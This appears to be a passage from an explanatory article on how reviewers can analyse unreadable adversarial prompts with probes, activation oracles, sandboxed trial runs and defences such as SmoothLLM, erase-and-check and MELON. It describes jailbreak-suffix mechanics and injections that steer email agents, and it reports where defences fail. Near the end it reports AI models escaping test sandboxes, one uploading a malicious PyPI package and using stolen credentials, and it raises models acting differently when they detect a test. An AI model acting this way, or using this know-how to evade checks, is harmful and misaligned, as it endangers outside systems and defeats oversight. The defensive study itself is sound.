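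A translation can also work for the model but mislead a person. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". When the researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. In this context, "lack" evidently means something like "brief" to both models, which a reviewer could not have guessed from a dictionary.

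The researchers could tell good descriptions from bad ones only because they knew how the model behaved with the original word. Likewise, showing that a translation T is faithful to an unreadable string q requires comparing the model's replies to T with its replies to q, for instance by their KL divergence. Getting the replies to q requires running the model on q.

Without running the string, a reviewer can ask several models to translate it and compare the results. Agreement is weak evidence, since the models may all build a plausible sentence around the same recognizable word, such as "pirate". Asking a model to check its own translation may not help much either. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the overall design of a scrambled computer program but kept misleading names that someone had planted in the code. Prompts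 to verify the result did not correct them. Similarly, a model translating an email injection could identify the invoice correctly but name the wrong recipient.

An unverified translation can still help a reviewer design a trial run. If the translation mentions forwarding an invoice, the reviewer can supply a fake invoice and a dummy email tool and see whether the model tries to send the invoice.

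## Reading the model's internal activations

A model's translation of an unreadable string can be wrong. Someone who runs the target model can instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads the string. A model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token of its reply, so the operator can pause it at that point, before it has written anything or called any tools, and inspect the activations to decide whether to let it continue.

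The difficulty is working out what the numbers that make up the activations mean. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 32 layers, or about 13 million numbers for a 100-token prompt.

### How to build a probe

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations. To build one, researchers collect prompts whose labels they already know, such as "harmful" and "ordinary", and run them all through the model. For each prompt they record the activations at a chosen layer and token position. The last token is a common choice, because by then the model has taken in the whole prompt. If x is the resulting list of numbers, the simplest kind of probe computes

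p = σ(w · x + b).

Here w · x means multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the ordinary ones. The model stays the same. The operator then picks a threshold for p above which to raise an alarm, as with a perplexity filter.

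Probes need very little computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway to reply. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need to classify the same prompts.

A probe can easily learn the wrong property. If the harmful examples come from one collection and the ordinary ones from another, the probe may learn to recognise phrases common in the first collection. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes were over 98% accurate on the kinds of data they were trained on, but relied on trigger words and instruction patterns and failed on other kinds. A fair test therefore has to include kinds of input absent from the training data.

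### Optimised prompts look different inside the model

Melamed and colleagues, who found that optimised prompts contain many rare tokens, also trained probes to tell those prompts from the readable originals. At each layer of the same 17 open models and the story model, they took the last token's activations and calculated, for each activation j,

Δⱼ = (average of j over the original prompts) − (average of j over the optimised prompts).

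Probes trained only on the activations with the largest differences were highly accurate, even when they used just a few activations.

For comparison, the researchers trained probes to separate one set of ordinary prompts from another, and ordinary prompts from random ones. Both kinds of probe performed close to chance. The first result is expected, but the second is surprising because random tokens look nothing like a normal instruction and should be easy to detect. The second result needs an independent check. If it holds up, the successful probes were detecting something specific to optimised strings, not just gibberish.

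A method that doesn't use activations provides some support for such a difference. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when two safety classifiers disagree unusually strongly about the same text. It went off for 37 of 49 prompts with a GCG suffix, but for only 6 of the same 49 with a random suffix of equal length. This difference was statistically significant for three of the six pairs of classifiers tested, so it depends on which classifiers the operator uses.

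Melamed and colleagues then asked whether the activations that identify an optimised prompt also make it work. They set the most distinctive ones to zero and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Zeroing these activations changed the predictions more than zeroing random ones did, but at most layers it affected the original prompts about as much as the optimised ones. So the model doesn't seem to have a separate mechanism for optimised prompts that an operator could switch off.

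They also converted the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token, and measured the KL divergence between the predictions for each original and its twin. In chat-trained models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they differed more in the early layers but also converged at the end. Selection partly explains the convergence, since the researchers had kept only the twins whose answers were reasonably close to the original's. But the results still show that two prompts can produce very different predictions in the middle layers and lead to similar answers.

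A probe that separates natural prompts from optimised ones would put "Describe the star formation process." and its garbled equivalent in different classes, even though Vicuna gives much the same answer to both. It would probably put the garbled version in the same class as a jailbreak suffix, as a perplexity filter might. Melamed and colleagues suggest using these probes to warn a provider about suspicious prompts before the model has finished processing them. That would help an operator who wants to discard every optimised string, but not an auditor who needs to know what a particular string was for.

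### Detecting harmful prompts of an unfamiliar kind

Researchers can also train a probe to detect harmful prompts. David and Fomin tested how well this works on unfamiliar data. They used 13 public datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts (harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections). They repeatedly trained a probe with one dataset left out, then measured how well it detected the malicious prompts in that dataset.

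They also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The model never writes that reply. The software reads the activations at the end of the instruction, then restores the model's earlier state, so the user gets the same answer as without the check. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over the nine datasets, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

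| Model | AUROC without the instruction | Detection rate without it | Detection rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 31% (5% to 78%) | 51% (31% to 94%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 30% (8% to 65%) | 35% (0.5% to 77%) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 18% (2% to 54%) | 42% (4% to 84%) |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the plain Llama probe missed more than two-thirds of the malicious prompts. The AUROC figures look better because they average over all possible thresholds, including many that would produce far too many false alarms.

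The instruction helped Llama and Gemma a lot. When David and Fomin replaced "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels A and B, the AUROC improved about as much as with the original labels, but Llama's detection rate at the strict threshold was 8 points lower than with no instruction. On Qwen, the full instruction made little difference on average and sometimes made results worse. On one dataset of injections, it reduced the detection rate from 15% to 0.5%.

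An operator can't know in advance whether the next attack will resemble the easiest dataset or the hardest. None of the nine datasets consists of optimised gibberish, so these rates may not apply to unreadable prompts.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier at each layer of eight models and found that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts were already easy to separate in the early layers. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed, they then skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the replies to 94 of 100 ordinary prompts intact. They also counted a jailbreak as blocked when the reply was incoherent, which is reasonable if the aim is only to prevent harm.

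This was an easier test than David and Fomin's because the jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training set. The prompts were new but used the same type of attack, mostly readable instructions to play a role or ignore the rules. Kadali and Papalexakis state that their data contain no GCG suffixes or other optimised attacks, which they leave to future work.

### Probes in Gemini

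Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind included GCG-style suffixes in a study that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The study's probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens in the prompt, which has the same drawback as averaging perplexity over a whole document. The probe the researchers selected for further tests computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They compared both kinds of probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

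| Error | Average over all tokens | Highest window | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding prompt | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless question about security | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Misses a short, plain attack request | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Misses an attack request in a very long prompt | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Misses an attack request with a known jailbreak | 70% | 2.4% | 9% |
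| Misses an attack request rewritten as a story | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The very long prompts were mostly code, up to about a million tokens. The windowed probe found nearly all the attack requests in them, although its training data contained only short prompts.

The researchers made the known jailbreaks by applying published tricks to harmful requests. One trick was to append a suffix, as Zou and colleagues had done. The windowed probe missed 2.4% of these jailbreaks, a smaller share than it missed among plain requests, perhaps because the tricks made the prompts look more suspicious.

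This is encouraging, but 2.4% is an average over all the tricks, so the rate for GCG suffixes could be higher or lower. The suffixes were probably ready-made strings tuned on other models, in which case many of them may have had no effect on Gemini. Each prompt also still contained a readable request for help with a cyberattack. The result suggests that adding gibberish to such a request doesn't stop the probe from detecting it, but it doesn't show whether the probe would detect the same request if it were fully garbled.

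The probe did much worse when Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked the request into a story, another case where readable attacks were harder to catch than garbled ones. Kramár and colleagues add that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and that doing so may be extremely hard or impossible.

The researchers recommend using the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sending the prompts in between to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the 8% of prompts with the most uncertain scores, the combination made fewer mistakes than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

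### Predicting whether a suffix will work

Even a perfect detector of harmful requests would not show whether an attack will succeed. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, came closer to predicting this. They used GCG to generate 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model, optimizing each for a single harmful request. They then combined each suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, producing almost 900,000 prompts.

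GCG tuned each suffix for a single request, but most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality, and they examined the model's internal activations to find what distinguishes strong suffixes from weak ones.

The researchers first found where the suffix acts. A model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones through attention, so they blocked this flow from the suffix to various later parts of the text. Most of these blocks stopped the attack only occasionally, but blocking the flow to the formatting tokens just before the reply almost always stopped it.

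The suffix does more than make the model begin by agreeing. When Ben-Tov and colleagues began the reply with an agreeable phrase themselves, blocking the flow to the formatting tokens still made over 60% of the successful attacks fail for most suffixes.

The researchers also tried the reverse, replacing a failed attack's attention output at the formatting tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request. In most cases the failed attack then succeeded. The suffix therefore has most of its effect through a few formatting tokens at the end of the prompt.

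To measure how strongly the suffix affects those tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. At a given layer, let y be the attention output at the last formatting token. It is a list of numbers, and it is the sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. Let c be the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

D = (c · y) / (y · y).

This score measures the suffix's share of the total, counting only the part of its contribution that points in the same direction as the total. Suppose each list has two numbers, the suffix contributes (3, 1), and the request contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix's score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75 and the request's is 0.25. The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1.

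GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times those of other added text, including random characters, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the harmful request contributed unusually little. This may be why the model doesn't refuse, since the suffix has largely crowded out the request in the attention output by the time the model starts to reply.

The researchers next took 350 suffixes of varying strength and averaged each one's dominance score across a set of harmful requests. At layer 20 of 26, the rank correlation between this average and the suffix's universality was 0.55. The scores at the first and last layers showed no such relationship. Calculating the score requires the model to process the prompts but not to generate any tokens, so the score predicts universality from activations.

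The relationship held when the researchers used only one randomly chosen request. It also held when they looked only at prompts the model had refused, so the score does more than record that an attack has worked. Results on Qwen2.5-1.5B were similar.

A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so it is useful for ranking a batch of suffixes but not for judging a single one. Dominance scores also varied widely among failed attacks, so a high score doesn't mean that a suffix will work with a particular request. A low score doesn't mean that a prompt is safe, because handwritten jailbreaks can work without the extreme dominance of GCG suffixes.

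To compute the score, a reviewer needs the model's weights and must know which tokens belong to the suffix. The suffix is easy to identify when the request is in plain English, but not when the whole prompt is garbled. The score predicts only how widely a suffix will make a model comply with harmful requests, so a reviewer can't use it to predict what a garbled string in an email will make an agent do.

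Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to weaken attacks without first identifying them. For every prompt, their method takes the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the formatting tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. They tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts for each model, about 60% of which originally worked. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B.

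The side effects were small. Scores fell by at most 1 point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by about 1 to 2 points on AlpacaEval. An operator who only wants fewer successful suffix attacks may find this method more useful than a prediction. However, a success rate of 9% to 24% is still high if an attacker can keep trying.

### Describing activations in words

A probe tests for one property that its builders chose in advance. A reviewer with an unreadable prompt would rather ask an open question, such as what the model is about to do. Several groups have trained language models to answer such questions from activations.

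*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains an early version, called LatentQA. Researchers give the target model a prompt that produces a known trait, such as a persona or goal, and record the activations. They then train a second model to answer questions about that trait from the activations alone. One open problem is whether the second model remains accurate on activations unlike those in its training data, which unreadable prompts may produce.

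Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to make the second model more general by training it on about a million varied examples. These included questions about hidden system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from. The resulting model, which they call an activation oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. A user inserts the recorded activations into its input alongside a question in plain English.

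The test closest to an unreadable prompt used base64, a standard code that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. Each prompt contained an ordinary question and an encoded instruction, which the target model had learned to decode and follow without mentioning it. The oracle identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals.

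Base64 text is much easier to interpret than a GCG string, even though it looks meaningless to a person. It always decodes to a definite sentence, which a GCG string may not, and the target model in this test had been trained to decode it.

Another test measured how well oracles can report information that isn't in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Some of the errors may have occurred because the target models didn't store the facts in an easily readable form.

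*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then answering from that text. This works when the prompt is readable, but with an unreadable prompt the oracle would recover the gibberish and be no better off than a person reading it. Success on readable prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of success on unreadable ones.

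Evil twins would make a good test of this. The original instruction is the correct answer, and researchers could leave out twins that contain obvious keywords. If the oracle still identified the instruction, it would have to be using more than the visible words.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a similar tool but added a step that reduces each token's activations to the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. A language model then receives only those concepts and answers questions about what the target model is doing or will do. A separate procedure gives each concept a short description, so a person can check which concepts an answer was based on.

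The researchers tested whether the tool could recognise a jailbreak before the target model replied. They took 50 actions that Llama-3.1-8B normally refuses to explain, such as building a bomb, and disguised the requests in three ways. They kept only the prompts that produced harmful instructions. They then gave the tool the activations from the prompt, but not the reply, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about.

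When the request was disguised as a dream, the tool's answers mentioned the harmful action about 50% of the time, compared with under 30% for every other method, including LatentQA and asking Llama itself. The tool did worse when the request was hidden in a storytelling game, but giving it the full activations instead of the 16 concepts more than tripled its score there. For every method, the researchers tried three wordings of the question and reported the best score for each disguise, so a reviewer who could ask only once should expect somewhat lower scores.

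All three disguises were readable, and all the attacks in the test had worked. So when an answer mentions a bomb, the tool may have predicted Llama's reply or only detected the prompt's topic. To find out which, the researchers would need to include similar prompts that Llama refused and see whether the tool's answers differed.

Wrong answers are a practical problem too. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little information, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. A reviewer who asks about a garbled string will get a fluent answer whether or not the activations contain the information needed to answer.

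The list of concepts in Huang and colleagues' tool offers a partial check. Llama-3.1-8B often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The researchers asked their tool what the model was considering besides numbers, and about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This is consistent with the mistake, since 9/11 comes after 9/9 on a calendar. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, which is much stronger evidence than the tool's answer alone.

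A person trying to read an unreadable prompt would miss this kind of association, because nothing in the text mentions a date. But the researchers already knew what mistake the model made, and the earlier work had confirmed the cause by changing the model's activations and rechecking its answers.

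## Running the prompt in isolation

The most direct way to find out what an unreadable prompt does is to give it to the model in a setting where the model can do no harm, and record what happens. The reviewer doesn't need to understand how the prompt works or have access to the model's activations. But the model can respond differently on another run or under slightly different conditions, so the reviewer has to decide how many times to run the prompt and how closely to copy the real setting.

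### Setting up a trial run

Suppose an agent that handles a company's email has received a message containing a garbled string. The reviewer first copies the agent, keeping the same model version, system prompt, sampling settings and list of tools, since changing any of these could switch the string's effect on or off. The reviewer then replaces the tools with dummies. A dummy email tool records each message and reports that it was sent, but sends nothing. The reviewer also replaces the real invoices and passwords with invented ones. If each is unique, any that turns up in an outgoing message shows exactly what leaked.

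The reviewer then gives the copy an ordinary task that involves reading the suspicious message, such as summarising the morning's mail. They log every reply and attempted tool call, and repeat the task many times.

Agents sometimes make odd tool calls even without the string, so running the same tasks without it provides a baseline. If the agent emails an unexpected address in 6 of 300 runs without the string, chance could easily explain 9 of 300 with it, but not 60 of 300. Running the tasks with the string's tokens shuffled would show whether this particular string matters or whether any gibberish has the same effect.

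Building a dummy for every tool takes time. ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, avoided this by having a language model simulate the tools' replies. Researchers can also use a ready-made environment such as AgentDojo, which simulates agents for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Either way, the simulated replies differ from real ones, so a string that depends on the exact surrounding text might stop working.

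### Why one clean run proves little

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and compliance the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each of a set of harmful requests without changing the wording. A language model judged that half of the requests got at least one harmful reply. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that the observed success rate of jailbreaks rises with the number of replies sampled, and that much of the rise comes between a few samples and a moderate number.

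One bad run doesn't prove much either. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that a prompt may elicit a harmful reply once and then fail on every later attempt.

The count also depends on how the reviewer recognises a bad reply. When Nguyen and colleagues judged replies with a keyword check instead of the language model, the share of requests counted as successes rose from half to all. For attacks that put the request into a language with little training data, the average success rate was 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by the language model. A keyword check typically counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense. Tool calls are easier to judge, since the reviewer can check the log to see whether the agent tried to email a stranger.

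### What 300 clean runs can show

Let p be the chance that the string causes the unwanted behaviour in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For one clean run, this formula gives a limit of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Ten clean runs lower the limit to 26%, 300 to about 1%, and 3,000 to about 0.1%. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses a stricter, two-sided version, with 0.025 in place of 0.05, which raises the limit for 300 runs to 1.2%.

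Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the string will appear. If an attacker sends it to 10,000 copies of the agent, a 1% success rate means about 100 successes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a service that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That service would produce about one harmful output a day, and ruling out a rate that high would take about three million runs with no harmful output.

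The runs also have to be independent. If the reviewer sets the model to choose the most probable token every time, 300 runs will be nearly identical, and the reviewer will learn little more from them than from a single run.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the conditions the reviewer tried. Suppose a string always makes the agent forward an invoice, but only when the user has mentioned a payment earlier in the conversation. Repeating a conversation without that mention 300 times will produce 300 clean runs. If the reviewer instead used 300 different conversations drawn at random from real traffic, the 1% limit would apply to the average over such conversations. But if only 1 in 200 mentioned a payment, the sample would still have a 22% chance of containing none.

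*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that even innocuous rewrites of a query can change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. So a result for a string in one email may not hold for the same string in another email.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe directly

Some statistical methods can estimate a small probability without waiting for the event to happen by chance. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used such a method to estimate how often random prompts make a model produce an absurdly long response. Their program draws random numbers and converts them into the nearest tokens in a small model's vocabulary, 40 at a time. The prompts are therefore unreadable, although nobody has optimised them.

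The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. It makes small random changes to these to create a new set of 1,000, accepting only changes that keep the response above the length reached so far. It repeats the selection and changes until enough responses pass the target length.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the random prompts led to responses of at least 878 tokens. A tenth of the prompts in the next set reached 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of those in the set after that reached 8,118. In the last set, about a third reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is the product of these shares:

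0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

That is about 1 in 3,000, and the estimate took 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary random prompts would produce about one such response on average, too few for a reliable estimate. For GPT-5.4, the probability was 1.3%, and nearly all of the overlong responses consisted entirely of hidden reasoning. Newer models have since replaced both. In four test cases with more common events, the method's average estimates agreed with those from plain random sampling.

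These figures describe random prompts, not repeated runs of one suspicious prompt. They also depend heavily on how the program generates the prompts. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to choose the tokens, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100.

A reviewer could in principle apply the same idea to a single string by varying the conversation around it. But the method needs a score that increases gradually, so that the reviewer can identify which runs came closest to the unwanted behaviour. Length works well, but emailing a stranger is harder to score because the agent either tries or doesn't. The reviewer would need an intermediate measure, such as the probability the model gives to the first token of the email tool's name.

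### Running altered copies

A reviewer can also test copies of the string with a few characters changed, since small edits disable most GCG strings. If the original makes the agent send an email and the edited copies don't, the effect probably depends on the exact string, which suggests that a search produced it.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this fragility to defend against jailbreaks. It makes several copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It then runs every copy on the target model, and a judge decides which replies comply with a harmful request. If most comply, SmoothLLM returns one of those replies. Otherwise, it returns one of the others, which is usually a refusal if the prompt was an attack.

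GCG suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 when there was no defence. The SmoothLLM defence, which runs multiple copies of a prompt with randomly replaced characters, reduced both rates to below 1% with eight or more copies. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%.

The vote makes the likelier outcome even more likely. If damaging a copy disables the attack 80% of the time, at least half of ten copies will be harmless 99.4% of the time. But if damage disables the attack only 30% of the time, the vote gives a harmless result just 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single damaged copy.

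Robey and colleagues derived a mathematical guarantee by assuming that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and found that it rarely holds. On Llama 2, the success rate of GCG suffixes fell quickly as more characters changed, but levelled off above zero. They fitted this curve to the results for randomly replaced characters:

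success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

After six changes, about 4% of the attacks still worked. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker guarantee, in which a suffix with at least k changed characters fails with a probability that the operator estimates from test attacks. This guarantee is more realistic, but it holds only if new attacks are as fragile as the test attacks.

Running ten copies also takes about ten times as much computation, and damaging ordinary requests makes the answers worse. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoided this loss on an instruction-following test, with similar protection against GCG. In this variant, the model answers the original, undamaged prompt unless the vote detects a jailbreak. But by their published formula, the vote detects one only if every copy complies with a harmful request. If even one copy didn't comply, the model would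 answer a working attack in its original form, which is hard to reconcile with the protection they report.

The choice of judge affects SmoothLLM too. Models often responded to heavily damaged prompts by saying that the question was just a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges counted this as a successful jailbreak. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM worked better with Llama Guard as the judge than with a check for fixed phrases, but using Llama Guard requires running a second model.

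### Erasing the suffix

SmoothLLM has to run the target model on every copy. Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, gives the prompt and shortened copies of it to a separate safety filter instead. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit of d removed tokens. If the filter flags any version, erase-and-check flags the prompt.

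This supports a stronger guarantee. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions will be exactly the original request. A filter that recognises the request by itself will therefore catch it with any suffix up to that length, including new ones. The guaranteed detection rate is the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task, tested on 120 requests. With d up to 30, the method correctly passed at least 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and at least 98% using the classifier.

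For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the method needs 21 checks. If the attacker can put a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the method needs about 1,800. If the attacker can scatter the extra tokens, the number quickly becomes unmanageable, since a 100-token prompt contains about 1.2 billion sets of six tokens. Kumar and colleagues' test prompts were evidently much shorter, but erasing every set of up to six tokens still took 28 seconds per prompt with the small classifier.

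A faster version checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected over 90% of GCG attacks on the small classifier in less than 0.03 seconds each, but it has no guarantee.

The guarantee covers a recognisable harmful request with tokens added to it. A fully garbled prompt contains no such request, so erasing tokens can't reveal one. A filter trained on requests for bombs may also classify an order to forward an invoice as harmless, even after the garbled tokens around it are erased.

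### Later comparisons

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu et al., 2026) compares both methods with a perplexity filter and its own variant of SmoothLLM, in which a language model rewrites each damaged copy before the target model answers it. The table gives the success rate of GCG attacks and the accuracy on a test of following ordinary instructions.

| Defence | GCG success: Vicuna | GCG success: Qwen2.5 | Accuracy: Vicuna | Accuracy: Qwen2.5 |
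|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 19.4% | 38.1% | 61.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 37.7% | 61.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 12.0% | 19.8% | 31.3% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10.3% | 19.3% | 34.4% |
| Lin and colleagues' variant | 0% | 1.0% | 36.7% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check roughly halved the models' accuracy. Erase-and-check had passed nearly all of Kumar and colleagues' safe prompts, so its filter probably performed badly on the unfamiliar instructions in this test. The variant kept most of the accuracy, but with ten copies it took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 without a defence. The perplexity filter did best on GCG, with almost no side effects, but those attacks weren't designed to evade it. It hardly affected a readable attack on Vicuna, which still worked 96% of the time.

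Results for readable attacks conflict. In Lin and colleagues' tests, erase-and-check reduced the success rate of one readable attack from 98% to 6%. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested 100 handwritten jailbreaks on six newer open models, and the average success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 13.2% with erase-and-check and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. On Microsoft's Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%. Erasing half the prompt gave the same result as erasing a tenth, which makes sense if the harmful meaning runs through the whole text. Lin and colleagues may have got a better result because their filter was stricter, which would also explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary instructions.

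### Leaving out the user's request

When testing an agent, the reviewer can alter the user's request instead of the suspicious text. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if an injection has taken control of an agent, the agent's next action depends on the document it has read and hardly at all on the user's request. The agent should therefore take the same action when that request is removed.

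MELON checks this each time the agent is about to act. It starts a second run with everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise that content and carry out any instructions in it. MELON records the tool calls proposed in this run and compares them with the call the real agent is about to make. If they are similar enough, MELON stops the agent before the call goes through.

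The calendar entry described earlier contains an order to email a stranger. In the second run, nobody has asked about the event, but the model still tries to send the email. If the real agent proposes the same email, the order must have come from the calendar entry.

MELON also keeps the tool calls from earlier steps, because the second run may carry out the order immediately while the real agent finishes the user's task first. It compares only the calls. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the accompanying text, the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

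Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, using four kinds of readable injection. On GPT-4o, the attacks' average success rate fell from 16.06% to 0.24%. With no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 80% to 68%. MELON wrongly stopped nine harmless tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks, but some users may want the agent to follow such instructions. The second run also roughly doubles the cost of calling the model.

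Of 66 attacks that got past MELON, 48 succeeded through the text of the reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON can't detect these because it checks only tool calls.

The tests didn't include GCG strings, which could be harder for MELON to catch than readable orders. A readable order to email a stranger means the same thing whatever the user asked, but a string tuned for one conversation may stop working when the user's request changes. The second run then wouldn't produce the malicious call, and MELON would let the call in the real run through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that later attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B.

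MELON can also make an agent worse at answering questions from documents. *MINE* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, tested MELON on documents with injections designed to look relevant. Few attacks worked, but Llama-3.1-70B answered only 9.8% of the questions correctly on one set of documents and 0.86% on another, because MELON discarded the text that contained the answers.

### When the isolation fails

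A trial run is safe only if the copy has no access to the outside world. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. Instead, it registered an account at PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

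The logs existed, but nobody noticed the problem in time. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. This search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which became known in August.

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

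A short trial of a garbled email is much less likely to end this way, because these models had orders to attack a target and some of them worked for more than a day. But the reviewer doesn't know what the string will make the agent do, so before the first run it is worth trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and setting an alarm for any outgoing connection. Otherwise, a leak could go unnoticed until someone searches the logs.

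### When the model recognises a test

Even a perfectly isolated trial can mislead if the model behaves differently when its environment looks fake. Dummy tools give many signs of this, such as invented company names, an almost empty inbox or instant replies.

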